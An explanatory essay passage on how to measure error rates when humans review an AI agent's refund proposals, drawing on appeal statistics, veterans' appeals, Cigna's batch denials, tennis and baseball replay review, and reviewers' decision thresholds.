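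The two sets of figures cover different years, but much of the gap probably comes from who appeals. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the health policy organisation KFF, reports that only 11.5 percent of refusals were appealed that year and that 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded. Patients and doctors with a strong case presumably appealed more often than the rest.

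Counting only the refusals that insurers overturned would understate the number of wrong refusals. In 2018, insurers refused 1.5 million requests for advance authorisation and overturned 86,193 of those refusals on appeal, or about 6 percent. If 13 percent of the refusals were wrong, as in the 2019 sample, about 195,000 were wrong, and insurers left more than half of those in place.

### Which disputes people pursue

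Priest and Klein (1984) argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* that the legal disputes that reach trial are not a random sample, because parties settle some kinds more readily than others.

Their model places each case on a line. In a negligence case, the position might show how careless the defendant was, and the plaintiff wins if the carelessness exceeds the legal standard. Each side estimates the position with some error and uses that estimate to work out the plaintiff's chance of winning. They go to trial if the plaintiff's estimate of that chance exceeds the defendant's by more than (*C* − *S*)/*J*, where *C* is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, *S* their combined cost of settling, and *J* the damages at stake. If a trial costs 20,000 dollars more than settling and the damages are 100,000 dollars, the gap has to exceed 20 percentage points.

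Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* shows why close cases are more likely to meet this condition. A plaintiff who thinks the case lies exactly on the legal standard puts their chance of winning at 50 percent. A defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation lower puts the plaintiff's chance at 16 percent. The gap is 34 points, so the case goes to trial. If the plaintiff instead places the case two standard deviations below the standard, and the defendant's estimate is again one lower, the two estimates of the plaintiff's chance are only 2.2 and 0.1 percent, so the parties settle.

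Priest and Klein predicted that as both sides become better at judging their cases, the share of trials that plaintiffs win will approach 50 percent, whatever the legal standard. This assumes that both sides have equal stakes. If one side has more to gain or lose, it should win more than half. They also thought that the effect of which cases go to trial was too strong for anyone to infer much about the law or the quality of cases from how often plaintiffs win.

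Klerman and Lee's review finds strong evidence that trials are a selected sample, but only modest support for the 50 percent prediction. Later models and limited testing suggest that people can infer something from success rates.

The model does not closely fit appeals against review decisions. A customer whose refund claim fails usually cannot bargain with the company, and an appeal may take only a few minutes, so people with hopeless cases may appeal too. There is therefore no particular reason to expect an overturn rate near 50 percent. But stakes probably matter in a similar way. A restaurant may appeal a 4,200 dollar loss on thin evidence but accept a 60 dollar loss despite having a strong case. The overturn rate could then be lower for large refunds even if reviewers judged large and small claims equally well.

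### Anthropic's account bans

Anthropic's figures show how hard it is to interpret a change in the overturn rate. In January, Anthropic (2026) published totals for the second half of 2025, and in July it published totals for the first half of 2026.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
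| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold and the overturn rate more than tripled, while the share of bans that people appealed hardly changed. A larger share of Anthropic's bans may have been mistakes. Anthropic may also have become more lenient on appeal, or better at recognising its mistakes. A single faulty detection rule could have caused many of the 42,000 overturned bans.

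The reasons for the bans may have changed as well. Anthropic bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service, and opening an account from a country it does not serve. Someone wrongly banned for being in an unsupported country may be able to prove the mistake more easily than someone wrongly banned for misuse. Anthropic does not break down its bans or appeals by reason, so nobody outside the company can check this.

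The 10.6 percent rate is also based on the assumption that Anthropic had decided every appeal, but its help page has warned of longer response times than normal. If a quarter were still undecided at the end of June, the rate among decided appeals would be about 14 percent.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 0.4 percent of the number it imposed. An overturn rate is an average of the success rates of appeals against wrong and right decisions, so the lower of the two cannot exceed it. If appeals against wrong bans in late 2025 succeeded at least as often as appeals against right ones, and Anthropic had decided nearly all the appeals, it overturned at most about 3.3 percent of the right bans that people contested.

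The published figures are consistent with a wide range of totals for wrong bans. Suppose that Anthropic decided every appeal in early 2026 correctly. If half of the people it had wrongly banned appealed, there were 84,000 wrong bans, or 0.7 percent of all bans. If only one in twenty appealed, there were 840,000, or 7.4 percent. The people who never appealed may have been mostly spammers abandoning throwaway accounts, or they may have included many ordinary users who switched to another company's model.

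It is also unclear how far these figures reflect decisions by human reviewers. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes detection and enforcement systems that use classifiers, which are Claude models prompted or trained to recognise particular violations. Many of the bans may therefore have been automatic, although Anthropic does not publish the share. Lifting an automatic ban would be an override rather than a reversal, as at TikTok.

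### Random re-review

Random re-review removes the effect of who appeals, but the result still depends on how well the second reviewer judges the cases.

The second reviewer should judge the case *blind*, without knowing what the first one decided. The software can hide the first decision and its reasons, then compare the two answers. But the second reviewer should be able to see more than the first one did. If they saw only the saved screen from the oven case, they would probably approve the refund too, because the agent's summary left out the replacement.

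The US patent office guards against a similar problem. Under the USPTO's *Quality Review Program for Examined Patent Applications* (2022), specialists check a random sample of the applications that each examiner has allowed. For some of these, they also run their own search, which could find an earlier invention that the examiner missed. But the sample contains only allowed applications, so it cannot reveal those that an examiner wrongly refused.

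The sample has to be large enough to give a useful estimate of the error rate. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen decisions is wrong, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If 20 of 400 decisions are wrong, the estimate is 5 percent and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/400), or about 2 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 3 and 7 percent. A sample of 200 would give a margin of about 3 points. A margin of 1 point would require about 1,800 cases, which would take about 90 hours to review at three minutes each.

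The catering company could therefore learn within a month or two roughly how often its team makes mistakes, but it would need far longer to compare individuals. With 50 sampled decisions per reviewer, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so one reviewer might have two errors and another five by chance. Even the inspectors' 13 percent finding on refused medical care is fairly imprecise. Mondaq reports that they based it on 247 cases, which would mean a margin of about 4 points in a simple random sample.

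A company can sample riskier decisions more heavily, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 monthly decisions concern refunds above 1,000 dollars, and a colleague re-reviews 100 of these and 100 of the other 9,500. The colleague finds 8 mistakes among the large refunds and 2 among the rest. The right estimate for all decisions is 8 percent of 500 plus 2 percent of 9,500, which is 230 mistakes, or 2.3 percent. The sample's raw error rate of 5 percent (10 mistakes in 200 cases) is too high because large refunds make up half of the sample but only a twentieth of all decisions.

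The margin of error does not account for the second reviewer's mistakes, which can affect the result more than chance does. Suppose that 5 percent of decisions are wrong, and the second reviewer disagrees with 80 percent of the wrong ones but also with 10 percent of the right ones. The reviewer will disagree with 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 13.5 percent of the sample, and most of those decisions will have been right. The company could send every disagreement to a third person with more time to find the fact or rule that settles it. That person should also check some cases where the two reviewers agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

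### When competent reviewers disagree

Sometimes no fact or rule settles a case. If an oven arrives with a scratch on its side and the refund policy does not mention scratches, one sensible reviewer might refund 200 dollars and another nothing. According to a 2002 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the Department of Veterans Affairs acknowledged that two equally competent officials could read the same evidence in a disability claim and reach different decisions, because such claims often required difficult judgments.

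Calling either refund decision an error would be arbitrary. The company could count a decision as an error only if somebody can name the fact or rule the reviewer got wrong, and count other differences as disagreements. It should publish both numbers, because a manager could otherwise lower the error rate by relabeling errors as disagreements.

If the same disagreement keeps coming up, the company can settle it by changing the policy, for example by offering a fixed discount for scratches. For rare cases, a default may be enough, such as giving customers the benefit of the doubt on small claims. When one kind of mistake would be much worse than the other, as when releasing a new version of the agent, a disagreement between two competent people may be a good reason to wait.

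Some apparent errors are disputes about the rules. Medicare Advantage insurers refused some requests under their own criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. The inspectors counted these requests as meeting Medicare's rules, but acknowledged that official guidance was not detailed enough to determine whether insurers could apply such criteria.

When cases have a right answer, disagreement between reviewers can show their minimum error rate. If two reviewers disagree on 8 percent of yes-or-no cases, one of them must be wrong each time, so their error rates average at least 4 percent. The average could be much higher, because both may also be wrong in cases where they agree, for example if they trusted the same faulty summary.

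### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

An organisation that counts only the most obvious mistakes can report a high accuracy rate for years. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals hears cases from veterans who dispute decisions on their disability payments or other benefits, and those who lose can go to a federal court. In 1998, the Board set up a programme in which a team of attorneys checked a random sample of draft decisions and wrote to the Board's judges about any legal errors, so that they could correct them before issuing the decisions.

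The Board chose the drafts to be checked at random, so researchers could compare checked and unchecked drafts. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) analysed nearly 600,000 cases and found that the checks had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court reversed the Board. A companion article the following year, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues), drew on interviews and internal documents and concluded that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress and other overseers with "the appearance of accuracy". Ames had previously run the Board's quality review office.

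For more than a decade, the Board reported an accuracy rate between 91 and 95 percent. But when the attorneys had found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court sent the case back nearly three-quarters of the time, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019).

These numbers could both be correct if veterans mostly appealed the worst decisions. But SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, by two of the researchers, gives a more direct comparison. The attorneys found inadequate reasoning only one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions, a difference that veterans' choice of which decisions to appeal cannot explain.

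The Board's definition of an error explains much of the gap between its accuracy rate and the share of appealed cases the court sends back. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony to Congress on behalf of GAO, reports that the attorneys reviewing drafts looked only for errors the Board considered "undebatable", and that a majority of the team had to agree. In the 2022 financial year, they found such errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer of two appeal procedures, an accuracy rate of 91.9 percent. The court sent back more than 80 percent of appealed cases in the financial years 2019 to 2022.

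Judges could also ignore the attorneys' corrections, and the Board did not track whether judges made them. This may help explain why the checks had so little effect. One official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody verified it. The Board could not produce the original error data for two of the four years GAO examined. GAO recommended that the Board also study whether its judges decided similar cases consistently, but the Board disagreed.

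A case that the court sends back to the Board is not necessarily one the veteran should have won. About three-quarters of the reasons for sending cases back concerned inadequate explanations, and Board officials argued that the legal standard for explanations is so vague that the court can return almost anything. The two sides often agreed to send a case back without a judge examining it. Court officials replied that such agreements generally involve an admitted error or a need for more information. The 80 percent figure therefore overstates how many contested decisions had the wrong outcome, while the 92 percent figure leaves out defects that mattered to the court.

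A Board judge decides 25 to 30 cases a week, often with thousands of pages of evidence each, so the Board's error rates have little bearing on refunds. The Board also measured its own accuracy and used the result to defend its performance, and this conflict of interest is more relevant to the catering company. To avoid it, the company could have someone in finance, rather than the reviewers' manager, draw the sample and calculate the error rate.

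### Signs of nominal review

Even an accurate error rate may not show whether reviewers are judging the agent's proposals. If 3 percent of the proposals are bad, a reviewer who approves all of them without looking will be right 97 percent of the time. Such a review is *nominal*, because a person signs the decision without judging the case. An audit trail can contain signs of nominal review, but each sign has innocent explanations, and reviewers who know about the signs can avoid leaving them.

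| Sign | Innocent explanation | How a reviewer could avoid leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions take a few seconds | The cases are easy | Leave each case open for a minute |
| Almost no overrides | The agent rarely makes mistakes | Refuse a few harmless proposals |
| Many decisions at the same moment | One fact settles them all, such as a faulty batch of mixers | Space out the clicks |
| Supporting pages stay unopened | The first screen shows everything necessary | Open every page without reading it |
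| The same reason appears repeatedly | The same problem occurs repeatedly | Have a language model vary the wording |

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported an extreme example from 2022. Software at the US health insurer Cigna flagged claims in which a test or treatment did not match the patient's diagnosis, and company doctors then refused the claims in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

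Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. The figures are more than four years old and may not describe what Cigna does now.

Speed alone does not prove the refusals were wrong. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. If the company's list of acceptable tests was sound, a doctor could correctly refuse a mismatched claim in a second. But in that case, the people who wrote the list made the medical judgment, and the doctor who signed the refusal added none.

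One patient's claim shows how the list could fail. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no documented deficiency, though the test was meant to detect one. About seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the file and found the test medically necessary. Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal refusals of this kind.

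A low override rate means little until the company knows how often the agent is wrong. Suppose a reviewer judges 2,500 proposals in a month and refuses two. If random re-review shows that 3 percent of proposals are bad, the reviewer probably saw about 75 bad ones and approved nearly all of them. If only 0.1 percent are bad, the reviewer probably saw two or three, and two refusals are about what we would expect from a careful reviewer.

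The company could also test reviewers' attention directly by planting proposals it knows to be bad and blocking any payments they approve. A reviewer who approves 18 of 20 bad refunds is not checking them properly, however long each case stays open. The planted cases have to look like real ones, since reviewers who learn to recognise them could refuse those and approve the rest without checking. The company should also plant some sound proposals, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every bad one.

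## How people decide when others can overturn them

The prospect of being overturned may make reviewers more accurate, or it may only change which mistakes they make.

### Shavell's case for appeals

In a 1995 article, the economist Steven Shavell treated appeals as a cheap way to correct errors. Making every first decision very accurate is expensive, while an appeal costs money only when somebody brings one. This works best if people tend to know when a decision against them was wrong. Suppose a catering company refuses a refund of 1,000 dollars, and appeals overturn 80 percent of wrong refusals and 10 percent of right ones. An appeal is then worth 800 dollars on average to a customer with a good claim, but only 100 dollars to one with a bad claim. Any fee between those amounts would discourage bad claims while leaving good ones worth pursuing.

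In 2006, Shavell added that the threat of reversal can improve decisions even if few people appeal. A first decider who dislikes being reversed will lean towards the answer they expect a higher authority to give.

The refund team does not fit these assumptions well. One is that somebody contests both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, but customers hardly ever contest approvals. Another is that the higher authority is right. If reviewers know that the manager who hears appeals is generous, they may become generous too. Lerner and Tetlock found this kind of conformity among people who know their audience's views.

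Reviewers also need enough attention to be careful. *Calling Attention to Umpires' Inattention* (Dankelson, 2021) describes research by James Archsmith and colleagues on baseball umpires, who seem to have a limited supply of attention. They concentrate more when the stakes are higher, and difficult calls leave them with less attention for later ones. If reviewers have similar limits, the extra care they take over refusals that a customer might contest could leave them with less attention for approvals.

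### Line calls in tennis

In March 2006, professional tennis began letting players challenge line calls. The Hawk-Eye system uses several cameras to work out where the ball landed, and a large screen shows the result to the players and the crowd. If the result differs from the officials' call, the call is overturned.

In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026) studied the officials' first calls in 698 men's singles matches, 589 with this kind of review and 109 without it. Hawk-Eye had recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could check both sets of calls in the same way. The position data did not include the calls, so the researchers inferred them from what happened next. For example, if a player hit the ball out and still won the point, the officials must have called it in. Challenge records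 showed which first calls Hawk-Eye had changed.

With review in place, officials called in more of the closest balls. For balls that landed within 20 mm of the line, on either side, the share they called in rose from 42.8 to 49.0 percent, after adjustment for differences between matches. As a result, they made more mistakes on balls that landed out and fewer on balls that landed in.

| Mistakes in first calls | Change with review (percentage points) | 95% interval |
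|---|---|---|
| Ball up to 20 mm out, called in | +8.6 | −0.1 to +16.3 |
| Ball up to 20 mm in, called out | −4.1 | −11.4 to +4.0 |
| Ball 20 to 40 mm in, called out | −7.7 | −13.6 to −1.3 |

Without review, officials made the wrong call on about a quarter of the balls that landed up to 20 mm out, so a rise of 8.6 points is large. The estimates for balls within 20 mm of the line are imprecise, and the fall of 4.1 points could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for a difference between the two sides of the line. The change just outside the line exceeded the average change in the two inside bands by 14.5 points, which is statistically significant. When the researchers used only tournaments observed both with and without review, the difference shrank to 10.2 points and was no longer significant.

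Almog and colleagues suggest that officials were avoiding the more awkward kind of reversal. If officials call a ball in during a rally and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the challenger normally wins the point. But if they call a ball out and it was in, their call has already stopped the rally. The chair umpire, who oversees the match, must then decide whether the call hindered a player, and either award the point or order a replay. Players can dispute this decision too, so an official who wants to avoid an argument has a reason to call doubtful balls in.

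Officials who only wanted fewer reversals would have had a reason to go the other way and call more doubtful balls out. Within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 33.8 percent of mistaken "in" calls and 21.6 percent of mistaken "out" calls. For an organisation designing an appeal process, this suggests that how unpleasant a reversal is may matter more than how often it happens.

Another possible explanation is that officials learned from the replays to correct their earlier tendency to call very close balls out. A change of policy is less likely, because a leading tennis official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to make more "in" calls.

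Changes within matches also suggest that officials were reacting to being corrected. After Hawk-Eye changed an "out" call to "in", officials called more later close balls in, and after the opposite correction they called more out. The response to each additional corrected "out" call was 8.9 percentage points larger than the response to a corrected "in" call. Calls also shifted more after a successful challenge than after a failed one, so the interruption alone does not explain the change. But players choose which calls to challenge, and matches in which they win many challenges may differ in other ways.

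With review, officials' first calls on balls landing within 100 mm of the line were wrong 1.1 percentage points less often, a difference that is not statistically significant. Accuracy did not get worse on average, though it might have if officials had relied on Hawk-Eye to catch their mistakes. But on the hardest calls, serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 points from about 32 percent.

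### Which mistakes remain

Almog and colleagues show that officials make different mistakes once their calls can be reviewed. A tournament deciding whether to pay for Hawk-Eye can therefore reach the wrong answer if it estimates how many of its officials' existing mistakes challenges would correct. The table shows the raw figures per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line.

| Per 100 close calls | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" |
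|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, without review | 5.61 | 8.28 |
| Wrong at first, with review | 6.19 | 6.27 |
| Corrected after a challenge | 2.09 | 1.35 |
| Still wrong after review | 4.10 | 4.92 |

Review left 9.02 wrong calls in every 100, compared with the 10.20 it would have left if officials had kept making the same mistakes as before. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm and correcting them has no drawbacks, the benefit of Hawk-Eye was about 32 percent larger than a simple estimate that assumes officials' mistakes didn't change.

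The conclusion changes if a mistaken "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call. Suppose a mistaken "in" call does 4,000 dollars of harm, a mistaken "out" call does 400, and a court has 625 close calls a week. The simple estimate of the benefit of review is about 51,800 dollars a week, but the officials' new mix of mistakes reduces the benefit to about 46,000. Almog and colleagues assume that Hawk-Eye costs 50,000 dollars a week, so a tournament relying on the simple estimate would buy it and lose money.

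The catering company could make the same error if it counted the wrong refusals that appeals would correct and assumed that its reviewers would still decide as before. However, tennis officials decide in an instant, and a nearly perfect machine corrects them in public. Refund reviewers have a few minutes, any correction usually stays within the company, and they can reasonably argue that the second reviewer was wrong. They could therefore respond to appeals less strongly than tennis officials do, or differently.

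### Balls and strikes in baseball

Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate, and a ball if it did not. The batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately challenge the call, and an automated system then gives the final ruling on the stadium screen. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one whenever the system upholds the umpire's call.

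The risk of losing a challenge works like one of Shavell's fees, and it may deter good appeals as well as bad ones. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes a first inning in which Starling Marte of the Royals took a called third strike with two runners on base. Public tracking data put the pitch outside the automated zone, but Marte did not challenge, and the inning ended.

*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,114,256 calls by 141 umpires between 2015 and August 2026, and 8,447 challenges from 2026, of which 53.6 percent succeeded. The success rate for the whole season was 54 percent, according to *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026), and catchers did far better than batters.

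Lee and colleagues located each edge of the umpires' strike zone at the point where an umpire was equally likely to call a ball or a strike, which corresponds to the decision threshold. They also measured how sharply calls changed from balls to strikes around that point, which shows how well umpires told the two apart. In 2026, every edge except the top moved inwards by more than the trend since 2015 predicted, while the sharpness of the change stayed close to its own trend. Umpires had therefore become less willing to call borderline strikes, without becoming noticeably better at judging borderline pitches than the trend predicted.

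The effect on mistakes depended on the pitch. Between 2015 and 2025, umpires called strikes on 41.9 percent of the four-seam fastballs that passed just outside the zone. This fell to 25.0 percent in 2026, while the share of fastballs just inside the zone that they wrongly called balls hardly changed. For changeups, a slower pitch, the share just outside the zone that umpires wrongly called strikes fell from 40.8 to 20.2 percent, but the share just inside that they wrongly called balls rose from 13.3 to 18.1 percent.

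These changes may have little to do with the threat of a challenge. Baseball redefined the strike zone in the same year, so umpires may simply have been learning its new edges. According to the MLB Players Association's *ABS Challenge Strike Zone Comparison*, the proposed zone was lower at the top and higher at the bottom than the existing one for many hitters. Lee and colleagues tried to adjust for the new definition when they measured the edges, but every umpire began using the new zone and facing challenges at the same time. The error rates are even harder to interpret, because calls from earlier seasons are measured against the 2026 zone.

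The pattern of challenges also suggests that the new zone mattered more than the threat of being overturned. When a call was wrong by between one and three inches, fielding teams challenged roughly 31 to 65 percent of pitches wrongly called balls, while batting teams challenged only 19 to 30 percent of those wrongly called strikes. A wrong ball was therefore more likely to be overturned than a wrong strike. An umpire who wanted to avoid being overturned would have called more borderline strikes, yet umpires called fewer.

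Lee and colleagues also studied how umpires responded to having a call overturned. When the system changed a ball to a strike, the umpire's strike zone expanded for the rest of the game, mainly at the edge where the mistake had occurred. When it changed a strike to a ball, the zone seemed to shrink, but not by a statistically significant amount. Neither change was detectable at the start of the umpire's next game. A refund reviewer who loses an appeal might similarly be cautious for an afternoon and then return to old habits.

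Baseball may also offer a closer test of one-sided appeals, because when one team has used up its challenges and the other has not, only mistakes against the second team can be overturned. According to Almog and colleagues, *Avoiding Being Caught*, a 2026 working paper by Constantine Michopoulos and colleagues, shows that unequal challenge pressure can shift umpires' thresholds for calling strikes within a game. This evidence is useful because the strike zone does not change between innings.

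A rougher analysis by the fan site Razzball found little change in umpires' overall error rate. On 91,034 borderline pitches, umpires missed 17.3 percent of calls when a team had both challenges left and 18.1 percent when it had none. But the site did not separate pitches wrongly called balls from those wrongly called strikes, so an increase in one kind of mistake could have offset a decrease in the other.

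Long before anyone could challenge their calls, baseball umpires were reluctant to make a call that would end a batter's turn. Green and Daniels, in *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*, analysed more than a million calls from 2009 to 2011. A third strike puts the batter out, and a fourth ball lets the batter walk to first base. Umpires were less willing to call a strike when the batter already had two strikes, and more willing when the batter had three balls. With two strikes, the chance of another called strike fell by as much as 19 percentage points in the corners of the strike zone. Reviewers might similarly hesitate to close a customer's account, whether or not the customer can appeal.

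### Video review in football

In football, video assistant referees (VARs) check the main incidents in a match, chiefly goals, penalties and red cards, without anyone having to appeal. They can generally recommend a change only if the referee made a clear and obvious error or missed a serious incident. They can review penalties the referee did not give as well as those the referee gave, so both kinds of mistake can be corrected.

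Lee and colleagues report that studies of VAR have found it reduces referees' bias towards the home team but doesn't remove it. In 2019, Carlos Lago-Peñas and colleagues compared matches in the top Italian and German leagues before and after VAR, and found fewer fouls, offsides and yellow cards afterwards. This is weak evidence about referees' thresholds, because players may also commit fewer fouls when they know that video is being checked.

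An organisation can deliberately favour the mistake that is easier to correct, as football does with offside. If an attacker may be offside but has a clear run at goal, the assistant referee can keep the flag down until the attack ends. A wrong flag would stop an attack that nobody could restart, whereas the video assistant referee can have an offside goal disallowed afterwards.

### Judges and the fear of reversal

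US federal judges sentence offenders using guidelines that recommend a range for each case. The rules on how closely appeal courts examine departures from that range have changed several times. In 1996, the Supreme Court told appeal courts to defer to trial judges. In 2003, Congress told them to judge departures afresh instead. In 2005, the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory and required only that a sentence be reasonable.

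Joshua Fischman and Max Schanzenbach used these changes in *Do Standards of Review Matter?* (2011) and found that trial judges departed from the guidelines more freely when appeal courts deferred to their decisions. This supports Shavell's idea that deciders anticipate review, but the changes also affected sentencing in other ways. The 2003 law restricted the grounds for lenient sentences, and the 2005 ruling gave judges more freedom regardless of what the appeal courts did. The study also does not show whether sentences closer to the guidelines were better.

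Researchers disagree about how much judges fear being reversed. Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati and Eric Posner (2012) compared regions by how easily trial judges could predict the appeal court's views. Trial judges published more opinions and were upheld more often where the appeal judges had similar politics. They published fewer but higher-quality opinions where the appeal judges were politically divided. Choi and colleagues concluded that trial judges try to protect their reputations while limiting their workload.

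David Klein and Robert Hume (2003) found little evidence that fear of reversal by the Supreme Court influences appeal judges. In the search-and-seizure cases they examined, judges did not follow the Court's preferences more closely when review was more likely. The Court hears so few cases that an appeal judge has little reason to worry about any particular one, and many judges may follow its rulings because they think it is their job. The catering company's reviewers may likewise ignore the possibility of being overturned if it rarely happens.

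Criminal trials come closest to the refund team's situation. In the United States, a convicted defendant can appeal, but the prosecution cannot appeal an acquittal. The legal scholar Kate Stith argued in 1990 that this gives trial judges a reason to resolve doubtful points of law in the defendant's favour, because a mistake in that direction is much less likely to lead to a reversal. Her argument is about judges' incentives and does not measure how they actually rule. Many people would accept this bias because they consider convicting an innocent person worse than acquitting a guilty one, but a company that pays false refunds has no comparable reason to welcome a drift towards approval.

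### When only refusals come back

The refund team's decision threshold depends on how much a reviewer would regret each kind of mistake. If a wrong approval causes regret *A* and a wrong refusal causes regret *R*, a reviewer who wants to minimize expected regret will refuse a refund when the probability that the claim is bad exceeds *R*/(*A* + *R*).

Suppose a wrong approval feels 4.5 times as bad to a claims reviewer as a wrong refusal. The reviewer refuses a claim when the chance that it is bad exceeds 1/(4.5 + 1), or about 18 percent. The company then introduces appeals, which only refused customers use. Being overturned is embarrassing, so a wrong refusal now feels 3.5 times as bad as before. The threshold rises to 3.5/(4.5 + 3.5), or about 44 percent, even though the reviewer is no better or worse at spotting bad claims.

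To see how this changes the number of mistakes, take the 10,000 monthly proposals from earlier, of which 300 are bad. At first, reviewers approve 100 of the bad ones and refuse 200 good ones. Assume that reviewers' suspicion of a claim follows a bell curve, with the same spread for good and bad claims but a higher average for bad ones. The original mistakes then imply that the two averages are about 2.5 standard deviations apart. The table uses the same costs as before, $4,200 for a wrong approval and $300 for a wrong refusal.

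| | Before appeals | After appeals | Cheapest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers refuse when the chance of a bad claim exceeds | 18% | 44% | 7% |
| Bad claims approved | 100 | 158 | 55 |
| Good claims refused | 200 | 54 | 559 |
| Total mistakes | 300 | 212 | 614 |
| Cost of mistakes | $480,000 | $679,800 | $398,700 |

The drift towards approval cuts the number of mistakes by almost a third but raises their cost by about 42 percent. A manager could easily miss the problem because successful appeals also fall, which makes the reviewers appear to have improved. If half of the wrongly refused customers appeal and win, successful appeals drop from 100 a month to 27.

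The threshold that minimizes the company's own costs is 300/(4,200 + 300), or about 7 percent. It produces twice as many mistakes as the original, and nearly all of them fall on honest customers. Some companies would pay more to avoid that. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about risk scores in criminal courts, where choosing the threshold for "high risk" is a value judgment that cannot be settled with data.

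The costs in the table don't account for errors corrected on appeal. If appeals cut the average cost of a wrong refusal from $300 to $200, the threshold with the lowest cost falls from about 7 to 5 percent. The company should therefore want its reviewers to refuse a little more readily, much as assistant referees in football are encouraged to keep the flag down when a review can correct the mistake. But reviewers have an incentive to refuse less readily, since refusals are the decisions that get appealed.

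The drift is not certain. Tennis officials made more mistakes of the kind that challenges corrected more often, apparently because the other kind was more awkward to put right. If a refusal overturned on appeal brings the reviewer only a short note, while a wrong approval leads to an interview with the head of finance, reviewers may drift towards refusal instead. The company needs to look at what happens to reviewers after each kind of mistake, as well as how often each kind comes to light.

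### Possible remedies

The most obvious remedy is to check approvals as well as refusals. Random re-review does this, but a small sample makes little difference. With a monthly sample of 200, a wrong approval has only a 2 percent chance of being reviewed again, compared with 50 percent for a wrong refusal in the example. The company would have to sample far more approvals to narrow that gap substantially.

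Baseball provides the nearest thing to a test. Umpires call about 400,000 pitches a season, according to the University of Texas at Austin (2007), too many to check by hand. In the 2000s, a computer system recorded pitches in some ballparks, so the league could check umpires' calls even when no player had complained. In *Strike Three*, Christopher Parsons, Daniel Hamermesh and colleagues examined pitches from the 2004 to 2006 seasons and found that umpires favoured pitchers of their own race or ethnicity, but only where scrutiny was low, including in ballparks without the computers.

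The finding is disputed. *Is There Racial Bias Among Umpires?*, from the Society for American Baseball Research, questions whether the data show widespread bias. The reported effect was small, with umpires calling a strike about 1 percent more often for a pitcher of their own race. Even if the finding is right, the study is about racial bias, so it only indirectly supports the idea that checking people's decisions stops them from drifting towards approval.

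A second possibility is to correct reviewers privately. Almog and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which workers used AI advice less, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. This suggests that people respond to being watched, but the experiment did not involve reversals, and neither the tennis nor the baseball study compared public with private correction. Keeping lost appeals out of a reviewer's annual assessment may not be enough, because tennis officials' calls still appear to have shifted during the first couple of years of Hawk-Eye, when its results did not count in their formal evaluations.

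Which decisions the feedback covers may matter as much as who sees it. During a game, baseball umpires receive automated rulings only on contested pitches, which are not a representative sample of their calls. Likewise, a refund reviewer who hears only about refusals overturned on appeal would conclude that they refuse too often, even if they approve too often. A monthly private report on randomly chosen decisions, including correct ones, would give a fairer picture. It would also remind reviewers more regularly than occasional reversals do, which could help if the effect of a single correction fades as quickly as it did in baseball.

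The company could also penalise reviewers' mistakes in proportion to the harm they do. In the refund example, a wrong approval costs 14 times as much as a wrong refusal, so a scorecard that treats them equally would still reward approving too often. Weighting them 14 to 1 would fix this in principle, but one wrong approval in a reviewer's sample of 50 would then outweigh a dozen wrong refusals, and the score would depend mostly on luck. Applying the weights to the whole team's results would be safer. Another option is to make both kinds of correction equally simple for the reviewer, with the same short notice and no interview for an ordinary mistake. The tennis results make this worth trying, but they come from a sport in which the remedies were always unequal, so they do not show what happens when an organisation equalises them.

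Whichever remedy it chooses, the company should track the number of refusals. In the example, refusals fall from 400 to 196 a month when reviewers drift towards approval, and the company can see this without re-reviewing any decisions. The share of approvals that are wrong rises only from about 1.0 to 1.6 percent, and the company would need to sample several thousand approvals to detect that reliably. Refusals could also fall because the agent proposes fewer bad refunds. To distinguish the two causes, the company could plant the same mix of bad claims before and after it introduces appeals. If reviewers caught two-thirds of them before and fewer than half afterwards, an improvement in the agent could not explain the change.

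## Whether a second chance makes people less careful

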